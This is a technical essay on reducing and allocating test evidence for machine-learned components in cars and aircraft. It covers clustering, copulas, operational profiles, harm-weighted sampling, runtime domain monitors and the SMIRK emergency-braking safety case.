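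Weather, time of day and task do not vary within a micro-domain, so this method removes those dimensions there. For example, if developers split 1,048,576 cells into four micro-domains by weather, each has 262,144 cells. The total for the whole domain is unchanged, but developers can finish one micro-domain and put it into service before they start on the next.

Using cubes removes dimensions from the whole domain because size and position replace object type. This is a form of grouping and needs the same check, because a dark, wet tarpaulin may return fewer laser readings than a cube of the same size.

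### Clusters of scenarios

Developers can also group similar scenarios and test only a few from each group. Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Design Domain-Driven Coverage for the Safety Argumentation of Automated Vehicles*, propose a way to choose test scenarios when many parameters vary and the distribution of each is known. According to Stefani and colleagues, the method starts from k-means clustering and adapts the clusters to conditions set in advance. A k-means program places k centres among the scenarios, assigns each scenario to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its scenarios, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change.

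Clustering keeps every dimension and cell in the domain but takes many cells off the list of tests. This is safe if the scenarios in a cluster succeed or fail together. They may not, because the program groups scenarios by the distance between their parameter values, without data on the component's errors. In an invented example, a cluster of 200 braking scenarios contains 30 with a low sun on a wet road, and the component fails only in those 30. Testing a single scenario chosen at random would have an 85% chance of missing the problem. Stefani and colleagues criticise the method for not accounting for interactions between parameters.

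*Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving* groups scenarios from recorded highway traffic. When clusters come from recorded traffic, a situation that nobody recorded cannot form its own cluster.

### Copulas and subset simulation

Statistical dependences need a different tool. A copula is a function that joins the separate distributions of several parameters into one joint distribution. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) gives the formal definition and the theorem behind it, which is due to Sklar:

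F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

Here Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that parameter i is at most xᵢ, F is the probability that this holds for all the parameters at once, and C is the copula. Developers can measure each parameter separately and then add the dependence between them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does this for encounters between cars, using a Gaussian copula, which describes the dependence by correlations.

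Suppose two parameters each spend a tenth of the time in their worst range. If they are independent, both are in their worst ranges at once 1% of the time. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.8, this rises to about 5.6%. With a correlation of −0.8, it falls below 0.003%, and the combination becomes a candidate for removal.

A vine copula builds the joint distribution from pairs of parameters, so each pair can have its own form of dependence. Ten parameters make 45 pairs, and developers have to estimate the dependence in each one from data. According to Stefani and colleagues, Höhndorf and colleagues (2024) combined vine copulas with subset simulation to estimate how often a system fails under realistic conditions.

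Subset simulation estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. For a collision avoidance system, developers might simulate 1,000 encounters, keep the 100 with the smallest separation, generate 900 new ones that resemble them, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and the worst tenth in the sixth stage are all collisions, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes about 5,500 simulations, whereas random sampling would need a million on average to find one collision. The method can still miss a failure that is very different from the encounters kept in the early stages.

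A copula keeps all ten parameters, so it doesn't reduce the number of dimensions. It removes cells only if an authority agrees that improbable cells can be deleted. Otherwise it only helps developers decide which cells to test first, as Stefani and colleagues emphasise. An authority that does accept a probability limit should apply it to the total probability of the deleted cells. If developers delete 100,000 cells, each with a probability of up to one in a million, they may have deleted as much as 10% of the situations the system will meet.

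### A test for any reduction

A developer may safely leave a cell out of the evidence only if its conditions do not occur in operation, or if no output the component could give there, correct or wrong, can lead to harm. If only the correct output is harmless, leaving the cell out assumes that the component gives the correct output, which is what the tests should show. Grouping and clustering keep the cells in the claim and let one test stand for several, so they rely instead on the premise that the component behaves alike across those cells.

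Each premise needs someone with the knowledge to support it, and often this is not the team that built the component.

| Reduction | What must be true | Who could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping types of precipitation | The component fails equally often throughout each group | Machine learning engineers, by testing inside the groups |
| Fixing the intruder's vertical rate | Intruders fly level during the whole encounter | Air traffic specialists, for particular airspace; it is false in general |
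| Fixing the previous advisory | The nine networks behave alike in each cell | The developers, by running all nine |
| Altitude bound | The own aircraft never exceeds 3,200 ft/min, the intruder stays level, and the aircraft separate horizontally after closest approach | Aircraft performance engineers for the climb rate, air traffic specialists for the rest |
| Deleting diverging encounters | The gap is already large enough, and no advisory could close it in time | Flight dynamics engineers, for roughly one in ten of the deleted cells |
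| Replacing obstacles with cubes | Detection depends only on size and position | Sensor engineers, with real objects |
| Testing a few scenarios per cluster | Scenarios in a cluster succeed or fail together | Testers, by running several from each cluster, including the most extreme |
| Deleting improbable cells | The estimated distribution is right for rare combinations, and their total risk is tolerable | Operators, with data from use; the authority decides what is tolerable |

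## Covering every combination or covering what is common

After removing the cells they can justify removing, developers must decide how to spread their tests over the rest. They can test every cell, however rare its conditions, or draw tests at random in proportion to use, so that conditions that make up 5% of use make up about 5% of the tests. In the running example of ten parameters with four ranges each, showing that every cell has a failure rate below 0.001 takes about 3.1 billion tests. Showing only that the average failure rate over all use is below 0.001 takes 2,995.

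### The case for testing every cell

Developers who test every cell don't need to know how often each condition occurs. Frequencies change when an airline opens a route to a hotter country or a car maker starts selling in Norway. The average failure rate from the old mix then no longer applies, but the failure rates of individual cells mostly still do. Some systems also exist to handle rare situations. A collision avoidance system, for example, handles close encounters that most flights never have. An attacker can also seek out conditions that almost never occur by chance.

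The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for nearly complete coverage in its concept paper on machine learning. EASA published the second issue on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). Objective DM-08, on data management, requires the test data to cover the whole domain with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Stefani and colleagues read this objective and LM-16, on the learning process, as requiring evidence that verification leaves no safety gap inside the domain. EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into hypercubes (multidimensional cells) to check how densely the data fill it and how stable the model is.

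Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A test set with one test in each cell is complete, but gives a snowstorm the same weight as a clear day. A representative set of 3,000 tests can cover at most 0.3% of the 1,048,576 cells. Meeting both requirements without weighting the results takes a set large enough for even the rarest cell to appear in its proper share. Stefani and colleagues point out that the guidance does not settle how to demonstrate the necessary level.

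EASA and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace proposed a check in their joint report, ForMuLA. As Stefani and colleagues describe it, developers divide the component's domain into subspaces and verify that each contains enough examples. They can choose the examples by Latin hypercube sampling. For 100 tests, this method divides each parameter's range into 100 slices and places exactly one test in each slice. The tests cover each parameter evenly but include at most 100 combinations of values.

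The ForMuLA case study applied the check to only two categorical variables, mission pattern and operating environment, and the reviewers judged the result by looking at a plot. Stefani and colleagues object that the report specifies neither the size of the subspaces nor a numerical measure of coverage. A plot of two variables also reveals little about how the check would work with ten variables.

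EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring the general framework into the regulations for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. Meanwhile, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, has been working on an industry process standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

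### The case for tests drawn from use

If Opᵢ is the share of use that falls in cell i under the operational profile, and λᵢ is the component's failure rate there, the failure rate over all use is

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

A tester who follows the profile picks cell i with probability Opᵢ, and the component then fails with probability λᵢ. Each test therefore fails with probability λ, so 2,995 passes give 95% confidence that λ is below 0.001, whether the domain has 256 cells or a million. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as precise for a large country as for a small one.

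A component with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit, would pass all 2,995 tests only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that tolerates some failures. If p₀ is the limit and p the rate that the developers expect, they need

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here z₁ and z₂ depend on the tolerated chances of rejecting a good component and accepting a bad one. If both chances are 5%, each z is about 1.645. For p₀ = 0.001 and p = 0.0005, the test needs about 31,500 cases, ten times as many as before, but the number of parameters does not appear in the formula.

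Tests drawn from real operation also include conditions that nobody listed. For the flight envelope, the developers left air temperature off the list and tested only in winter. A random sample of takeoffs from the whole year would have included hot days in proportion to how often they occur, while testing every listed combination might not have.

The result is valid only if the tests follow the profile. In an example from Wiesbrock, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker promises 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results to match this ratio.

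Weighting makes the result less precise, because most of the uncertainty then comes from the animal with fewer tests. The 1,000 tests with only 100 dogs give about as precise an answer as 335 tests in the right proportions. Wiesbrock recommends the same kind of weighting for results from combinatorial testing, but warns that their statistical significance changes. Every class of conditions with a more than negligible probability must also have some tests, since no weight can make up for a class without any.

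### Where the number of parameters returns

Developers who can sample from real operation do not need to write the profile down. Before release there may be no operation to sample from, and someone has to specify how often each combination should occur in a simulator. Ten parameters with four ranges each require 1,048,575 probabilities. If the parameters are independent, 30 are enough, and if the only dependencies are between pairs of parameters, 435 are enough.

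Errors in the profile can make the claimed failure rate too low. If the tests omit conditions that make up 1% of use, the true failure rate could be almost one percentage point higher than the tests suggest, because the component might always fail in those conditions. To support a claimed failure rate of 0.001, the tests must therefore omit less than 0.1% of use, unless the developers have other evidence about the missing conditions.

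In a 2026 report, Wiesbrock proposes a way to specify a large profile, which he calls a probabilistically extended ontology. Developers list the objects and conditions in the domain and divide their properties into classes. They then state how often each class occurs on its own and use simple functions to describe dependences, such as the tendency for temperatures to be lower in winter. An algorithm calculates the joint probabilities. Wiesbrock illustrates the approach for automatic trains, with weather, track curves, signals and road crossings.

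This lets people supply far fewer figures. However, as in the copula example, the separate frequencies do not determine how often two bad conditions coincide, so the probability of a rare combination depends heavily on which function someone chose.

Wiesbrock wants developers to refine the classes until the component's failure rate is likely to be uniform within each. He concedes that this is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that an approximate profile is better than none, citing an earlier experiment with a simple example. An approximate profile is reasonable for estimating an average, but less reassuring when rare combinations matter.

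The number of parameters also matters when developers make a promise about a particular condition. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train must detect people on the track with a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁸. Its detector misses people with light skin at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average failure rate is about 10⁻⁸, but the detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock therefore requires a separate bound on the failure rate for each group, with the other conditions distributed as they are for that group.

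Each such promise needs its own sample. With a limit of 0.001, a promise about night driving requires 2,995 nighttime tests, with weather and roads sampled at their nighttime frequencies. If night driving made up only 1% of use, a sample drawn from all use would need about 299,500 tests to include that many at night. Developers who make a promise about every cell again need 3.1 billion tests.

### A rare cell with most of the harm

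Averages can also hide danger when some failures do more harm than others. For a hypothetical stop-sign detector, a failure in one rare cell (a railway crossing with a low sun and a wet road) might do 100 times as much harm as a failure elsewhere.

| | Other conditions | Rare cell |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate | 0.01% | 5% |
| Harm per failure | 1 unit | 100 units |
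| Failures per million uses | 100 | 50 |
| Harm per million uses | 100 units | 5,000 units |

The rare cell accounts for a third of the failures and 98% of the harm. The overall failure rate is 0.00015, so the detector meets a limit of 0.001 and has a 64% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. On average, three of those tests fall in the rare cell, and there is a 14% chance that at least one of them fails. Placing 59 tests in the cell would give a 95% chance of at least one failure there. If the developers sampled tests from the profile instead, they would need about 59,000 to get 59 in the cell.

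They can instead choose each cell with a probability proportional to its share of use multiplied by the harm of a failure there. The rare cell then receives 9% of the tests, about 270 of the 2,995, and the detector has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. If sᵢ is the harm per failure in cell i and S is the sum of all Opᵢsᵢ, the chance that a test fails is

(Op₁s₁λ₁ + … + Op_ms_mλ_m) / S

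The numerator is the expected harm per use. In the example, S is 1.099, so 2,995 passes would show with 95% confidence that the expected harm is below 0.0011 units per use. Ordinary sampling would show only that the failure rate is below 0.001, so the expected harm could be as high as 0.1 units per use if all the failures occur in the rare cell.

| | Every cell | In proportion to use | In proportion to use and harm |
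|---|---|---|---|
| What passing shows | Each cell's failure rate is below 0.001 | The average failure rate is below 0.001 | The average harm is below 0.0011 units |
| Tests with ten parameters | 3.1 billion | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| What developers must know | The parameters and their ranges | How often conditions occur | Frequencies, and the harm of a failure in each cell |
| What they may overlook | Unlisted conditions | Rare, dangerous conditions | Conditions whose frequency or harm they underestimated |

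Weighting by harm seems the best default of the three, but it depends on hazard analysis to identify the dangerous cells beforehand. Developers who doubt their estimates can add a covering array. Running its 28 tests 14 times each adds only 392 tests and guarantees that every pair of values appears, including pairs thought harmless. These tests can expose defects, but they should not count towards the statistical bound unless they are weighted appropriately.

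### A reliability model built from cells

Dong and colleagues combine cells and the operational profile in a reliability model for classifiers, extending an earlier model by Zhao and others. Their running example is a classifier for points in a unit square, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The model has four steps:

1. **Partition.** The smallest distance between recorded points with different labels is 0.004013. The researchers make the cells slightly narrower, at 0.004, so that each should have a single correct label. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
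2. **Profile.** They place a smooth bump at every recorded point and add the bumps to estimate how common inputs are at each place. The height at a cell's centre multiplied by its area gives Opᵢ.
3. **Robustness.** They run the classifier on random points in the cell and record the share of wrong answers, λᵢ. The correct label comes from recorded points in the cell. If the cell is empty, they use the label that the classifier itself chooses most often there. If it contains conflicting labels, they set λᵢ to 1.
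4. **Weighted sum.** They multiply each λᵢ by Opᵢ and add the results to estimate λ. They also combine the uncertainties of the cells.

They tested the model on three artificial data sets.

| Data set | Cells | Error on the test set | Average over cells, equal weights | Model's estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
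| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the running example, using the profile clearly raises the estimate above the equal-weight average, because the classifier's errors lie mostly near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

The gap between the estimate and the test error is more troubling. If the test points follow the profile, the test error is also an estimate of λ, yet for the sparse data it is nearly ten times the model's estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the robustness of the classifiers. The treatment of empty cells probably contributes too. An empty cell takes its label from the classifier, so if the classifier is consistently wrong throughout the cell, its predictions match the wrong label and the model counts no errors there. This would also explain why the gap is smallest for the dense data. Dong and colleagues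 acknowledge that the labelling rule is a strong assumption if the classifier does worse than chance in some regions.

The published confidence bounds also need checking. For the running example, the estimate is 0.4891% and the upper bound is 0.4899%. Applying the researchers' formula to the variance they report, 0.000004, gives an upper bound of about 0.88%. The formula gives the published bound only if 0.000004 is a standard deviation.

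Images have too many dimensions to partition completely. Dividing the values of each of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit into three ranges would give about 10³⁷⁴ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to a few numbers, 8 for digits and 16 for small photographs, and estimate the profile in this compressed space. They turn a sample of the compressed images back into pixels, test small variations around each one, and take a weighted average of the failure rates.

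This makes the calculation feasible, but it no longer covers the whole domain. The weights may also distort the result. Each image is weighted by its estimated frequency, but the model already assumes that the images were collected in proportion to use. Common conditions then count twice, because they supply more images and each of those images has more weight. If two equally large regions account for 90% and 10% of use, the less-used region contributes only about 1.2% of the total weight. The weights would be right if the images were spread evenly over the domain.

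The researchers also applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects and a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training the networks to resist small changes improved the estimated reliability for digits, photographs and the underwater images. For the wheeled robot, the same training reduced a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to 0.81. The results suggested that such a loss can outweigh the benefit.

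Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats the cell estimates as independent, which they call hard to justify in practice, and assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. They consider learning a profile from sparse data in many dimensions an open problem, and they doubt that an equally rigorous model with weaker assumptions exists.

Their definition of λ also treats successive inputs as independent, although a vehicle's camera frames are not. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, model an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi, with each position depending on the previous one. They estimate the probability that it stays within 2 metres of the runway centreline. Their simulations covered clear and overcast conditions between 7.30 a.m. and 2 p.m. Someone would still have to relate that mix to the conditions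 at a real airport.

### Adding evidence from operation

Test results alone leave out use outside the domain, errors that the system catches, and mistakes in the test data. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, combine all of these in one bound:

P(unsafe output) ≤ (t + l)(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g)

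Here t is an upper bound on the failure rate in tests, l is the share of wrong labels, o is the share of use outside the domain, d is the share of failures that the component flags, and g is the share of out-of-domain use that it detects. The formula makes the worst-case assumptions that every use outside the domain causes a failure unless the component detects it, and that every wrong label hides a failure.

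In their example, the component may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs on German public roads without a warning. The developers want 99.99% confidence and have 100,000 test images that contain a stop sign. With tests alone, they can accept fewer than 149 misses. The requirement changes as they add other evidence:

| Evidence, added step by step | Highest permitted value of t |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.0020 |
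| 0.05% of use is outside the domain, for example in France | 0.0015 |
| The component flags at least 30% of its failures | 0.0021 |
| Satellite positioning detects about half of the out-of-domain use | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of the labels are wrong | 0.0015 |

These figures are illustrative. The labels cause the largest adjustment for the worse, and a safety case based only on test scores would ignore it. Better tests cannot remove this uncertainty. Even if t were zero, the labels and out-of-domain use would leave a bound of about 0.00095.

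Developers can measure the formula's inputs t and d on representative samples, but usually need expert judgement for o. Kläs and colleagues question the use of advanced out-of-domain detectors in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the domain. They make an exception for simple checks with measurable effects, such as checking the vehicle's location.

### Very low failure rates

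A limit of 0.2% per stop sign is feasible to test, but limits for whole vehicles are far lower. The lane-centring function on the US highway has to stay below 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million failure-free hours, or 34 years for 1,000 cars running non-stop on unchanged software.

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this objection in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, about software with failure-rate limits as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. They also argued that redundancy does not easily solve the problem. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 uses fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent, and confirming that independence would take about as many tests as confirming the combined figure directly.

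In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with earlier beliefs. If an observer initially considers all failure rates equally plausible, a system that has run for T hours without failure has a probability of T / (T + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has only an even chance of completing another 1,000.

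One reply is to start with stronger beliefs, based on the design and development process. Dong and colleagues mention several such methods, including some that start from a probability that the software is perfect. Suppose engineers can justify a 90% probability that a program never fails in its domain. Then about 750 passed tests, instead of 2,995, are enough for 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.001, whatever they assume about the other 10%. This could suit a short conventional program, but it is a poor fit for a learned component, which will almost certainly give some wrong answers. Dong and colleagues also note that the necessary prior knowledge is hard to gather.

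Rare-event methods such as subset simulation are another option because they need far fewer simulations. But their estimates apply only to the simulated profile. A claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁸ could be wrong if the simulator omits conditions that occur in even one hour in 100 million, and a few thousand hours of operational data cannot rule out such an omission.

Developers can also demand less of the learned component. Dong and colleagues use fault trees, which trace how component failures combine into a system failure, to divide the vehicle's limit among its parts. Other parts can then compensate for some of the detector's errors, so the detector's limit can be loose enough to test with 100,000 images. Developers must still show that those parts do not fail in the same conditions as the detector, and Butler and Finelli's objection applies to that claim too. For example, a camera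 and a laser scanner may both perform badly in heavy fog, so multiplying their average failure rates would understate the risk that both fail together.

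## Narrowing the domain and handling what falls outside it

Even after developers remove impossible cells and choose their tests well, a wide domain can require more evidence than they can produce. They can then limit the safety claim to fewer conditions. But the excluded conditions still occur, so the rest of the system has to recognise them and respond.

### A safety case for a deliberately small domain

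Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS and released the software, the data and the 34 items of documentation and evidence that the method requires. To make this feasible, they chose a deliberately minimal domain:

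- **Road:** asphalt, a single lane with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, open green fields on both sides
- **Car:** at most 70 km/h, headlights off, clean sensors, no other traffic
- **Pedestrians:** one at most, upright, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h
- **Weather and light:** clear, daytime, sun overhead

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, a second learned component, the anomaly detector, checks whether the object resembles the training data. Hand-written rules also check that the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. SMIRK then brakes at full power if its overall confidence is high enough.

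The system has an anomaly detector because of the hazard analysis. Missing a pedestrian can be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that is not a pedestrian can also be fatal, because a car behind may not stop in time, and the driver cannot counteract the braking.

The data had to include every type of pedestrian in the domain, every viewing angle, distances from 10 to 100 metres and partly hidden figures. The simulator had eight human figures. The researchers ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, for a total of 4,928, and added 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. They trained the network on three of the figures and kept three others for the final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker.

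| Requirement | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detects at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process ten images per second, and it did both easily.

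On the verification data, SMIRK does not meet all its requirements as written, either with or without the anomaly detector. Borg and colleagues conclude that the version with the detector meets them all, but they apply a limit of 3% to the five-frame sequences. The requirement allows only 1%, and the version with the detector fails that limit. The network alone passes that requirement but produces twice the permitted number of false detections.

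The detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 92% of them involved the road worker. With the detector running, SMIRK missed him in 3.8% of his images, compared with 0.13% for the woman. He probably looked least like the three figures in the training data. Road workers belong to the declared domain, so the detector rejected someone the system was supposed to protect. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps ignoring it, so a single wrong rejection can prevent it from braking for that person at all.

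The researchers then tested the whole system. Six parameters gave 2,430 combinations, which they reduced to 25 scenarios. These cannot cover every pair of values, although the researchers say they do, because six appearances and five crossing angles alone make 30 pairs. The published list contains 21 of the 30. The road worker, for instance, never walks straight towards the car or straight away from it.

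SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios and prevented a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. SMIRK did not brake for any of the simple shapes.

Borg and colleagues claim to have shown enough evidence that the learned component is safe within its domain. They also observe that even this narrow domain led to a large safety case. The tests did not vary the weather, light or road, but the team still had to write requirements, justify the data, verify the network independently and document its errors.

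The case leaves most questions about real roads open. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so they gave the network very few examples of things other than pedestrians. All the human figures share one radar signature. Borg and colleagues have not systematically analysed how the case would carry over to a real vehicle, but they expect the requirements to hold up and the work on data and deployment to change most. They also state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real car.

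### What the excluded conditions add to the risk

The risk of a narrowed system depends on what happens both inside and outside its domain. Let q be the share of operating time outside the domain, and a the rate of dangerous failures per hour inside it. Outside, the monitor overlooks a share m of the time, and the component carries on with failure rate b. For the rest of that time the fallback takes over, with failure rate c. The total is

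risk = (1 − q)a + q[mb + (1 − m)c]

Take some invented figures: q = 5%, a = 0.00001, m = 10%, b = 0.01 and c = 0.0001.

| Situation | Share of time | Failures per hour of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 95% | 0.0000095 |
| Outside, unnoticed | 0.5% | 0.00005 |
| Outside, in fallback | 4.5% | 0.0000045 |
| Total | 100% | 0.000064 |

About 85% of the risk arises outside the domain, most of it during the 0.5% of the time when the monitor has failed to notice that the system is outside. A safety case that covers only the component inside its domain addresses the remaining 15%. Halving the component's failure rate inside the domain would reduce total risk by 7%, while halving the monitor's miss rate would reduce it by 39%.

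Narrowing the domain of an unchanged component reduces risk only if the monitor catches some of the excluded conditions and the fallback is safer in them than the component. Suppose the component fails in fog at a rate of 0.0005 per hour, and its developers move fog outside the domain. With the monitor and fallback above, the failure rate in fog falls to 0.1 × 0.0005 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00014 per hour. Without a monitor, the rate stays at 0.0005, and the only difference is that the safety case no longer includes those failures.

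Developers may also stop collecting foggy images once fog is outside the domain. If the retrained component then fails in fog at 0.01 per hour, the rate in fog with the same monitor and fallback is 0.00109 per hour, more than twice the rate before they narrowed the domain.

The bound that Kläs and colleagues use for stop signs amounts to setting b = 1, which is cautious, and c = 0, which is optimistic unless the fallback is very good.

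### False alarms and availability

A monitor can also trigger the fallback when conditions are inside the domain. If it does so for a share f of the time there, the risk becomes

(1 − q)[(1 − f)a + fc] + q[mb + (1 − m)c]

and the system spends (1 − q)f + q(1 − m) of its time in fallback. Developers can usually make a monitor more sensitive, which lowers m and raises f.

| | Moderate monitor | Sensitive monitor |
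|---|---|---|
| Time outside that it misses (m) | 10% | 2% |
| False alarms inside (f) | 2% | 10% |
| Failures per hour | 0.000066 | 0.000033 |
| Time in fallback | 6.4% | 14.4% |

The sensitive monitor halves the risk but makes the function unavailable for about one hour in seven. Some users would stop using the function, and others would try to bypass the monitor.

The value of c depends heavily on the application. A robot arm in a laboratory can stop and wait, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Fallbacks also have their own domains. For example, pulling onto the hard shoulder works only where there is one. If a person takes over, c depends on whether they are paying attention and have enough time, and each handover may carry a risk that a constant hourly rate does not capture.

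### How a monitor checks conditions

The simplest monitors compare a measurement with a limit. A car can check its position against a map, its speed against a maximum and the time against sunset. Engineers can test these checks as they would any conventional part, so they can usually justify a figure for m. But the checks work only for conditions that someone has listed and a sensor can measure.

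Other monitors examine the component's input. SMIRK's anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. SMIRK's reduces the image to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of its original size. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects an object when the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004.

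Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background outweighed the object, and the autoencoder could not distinguish people from simple shapes. They solved this problem by giving it only the area around the detected object. The final detector therefore guards against unfamiliar objects more than against unsuitable weather, even though weather and light are among the tightest limits of SMIRK's domain.

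A common objection to learned monitors is that they need a domain of their own. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, was so unreliable at close range, where training images were scarce, that the researchers switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. At 70 km/h, a car covers that distance in half a second. A second learned monitor to check the detector would also need its own domain. Developers can end this regress with a conventional check, such as a distance limit, or with a measured error rate for the monitor.

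That error rate is hard to measure because, as Kläs and colleagues point out, there is no representative sample. The verification data for SMIRK contained 40 scenarios with cubes and pyramids. Even if all 40 were independent and the system rejected the object every time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it accepts fewer than about 7% of such objects. These tests would not measure how often it accepts deer or fallen branches.

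The monitor may also fail in the same conditions as the component. In the example, suppose half of the time outside the domain is harmless and the monitor catches all of it. In the other half, dense fog affects both the monitor and the component, so the monitor misses 20% of that time and the component fails at 0.02 per hour. The average miss rate is still 10% and the average failure rate is still 0.01 per hour, but the total risk rises from 0.000064 to 0.000114. The figure for b should therefore come from the situations that the monitor misses, since an average over all outside conditions can be too low.

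This is a reason to base the monitor on a different principle or sensor. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency recommend considering such diversity in their 2023 report, *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*. The options they list include conventional systems, a second AI system and a vote among several models. Participants in the pilot thought it would be hard to train an AI system to recognise that its own camera or lighting had failed, and preferred non-AI protection against such faults. A monitor can also check results instead of inputs. If a robot that handles radioactive material produces more waste than expected, something may have changed even if every sensor reading looks normal.

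### Adjusting the domain during operation

Safety cases usually define the operating domain for a vehicle in working order. In *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell and colleagues (2018) propose that the vehicle keep a representation of its domain and shrink it when a part fails. For example, a car that loses its radar might continue in clear daylight at low speed, where the camera is enough, but no longer drive in fog. The vehicle would be available more often because it would not have to stop for every fault.

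The safety argument gets longer when the domain depends on which subsystems have failed. If five subsystems can each be working or failed, there are 32 combinations, and each needs a justified domain. Developers can reduce the work by giving several combinations the same cautious domain, or by stopping the vehicle after any second fault.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance replace the sharp boundary with a changing level of confidence. For the valet parking system, they start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace it back through a fault tree to conditions such as fog, lighting and speed. They divide fog, for example, into five visibility ranges, from above 1,610 metres to below 60 metres. They then build a Bayesian network, which records how the probability of each state depends on the states that influence it, and include uncertainty from the model and its training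 data. During operation, the network uses measurements of the surroundings to calculate the probability that the detector is working correctly and the variance of that estimate.

Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time in clear air and 80% in dense fog. If sensor readings indicate a 70% chance of dense fog, the expected accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 99% = 85.7%. The car could slow down then instead of waiting for certainty that it has left its domain.

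This uses uncertain measurements better than a yes-or-no check does, but someone has to test the detector in each range to get the 99% and the 80%. If many conditions influence the detector together, the number of such figures grows like the number of cells. As with simpler monitors, the estimate does not reflect conditions that nobody listed.

### A declared domain that nothing enforces

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was controlling the steering and speed. The owner's manual limited the steering function to restricted-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but the software let drivers use it on other roads. In its 2017 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that manufacturers add safeguards to limit such systems to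 the conditions they were designed for.

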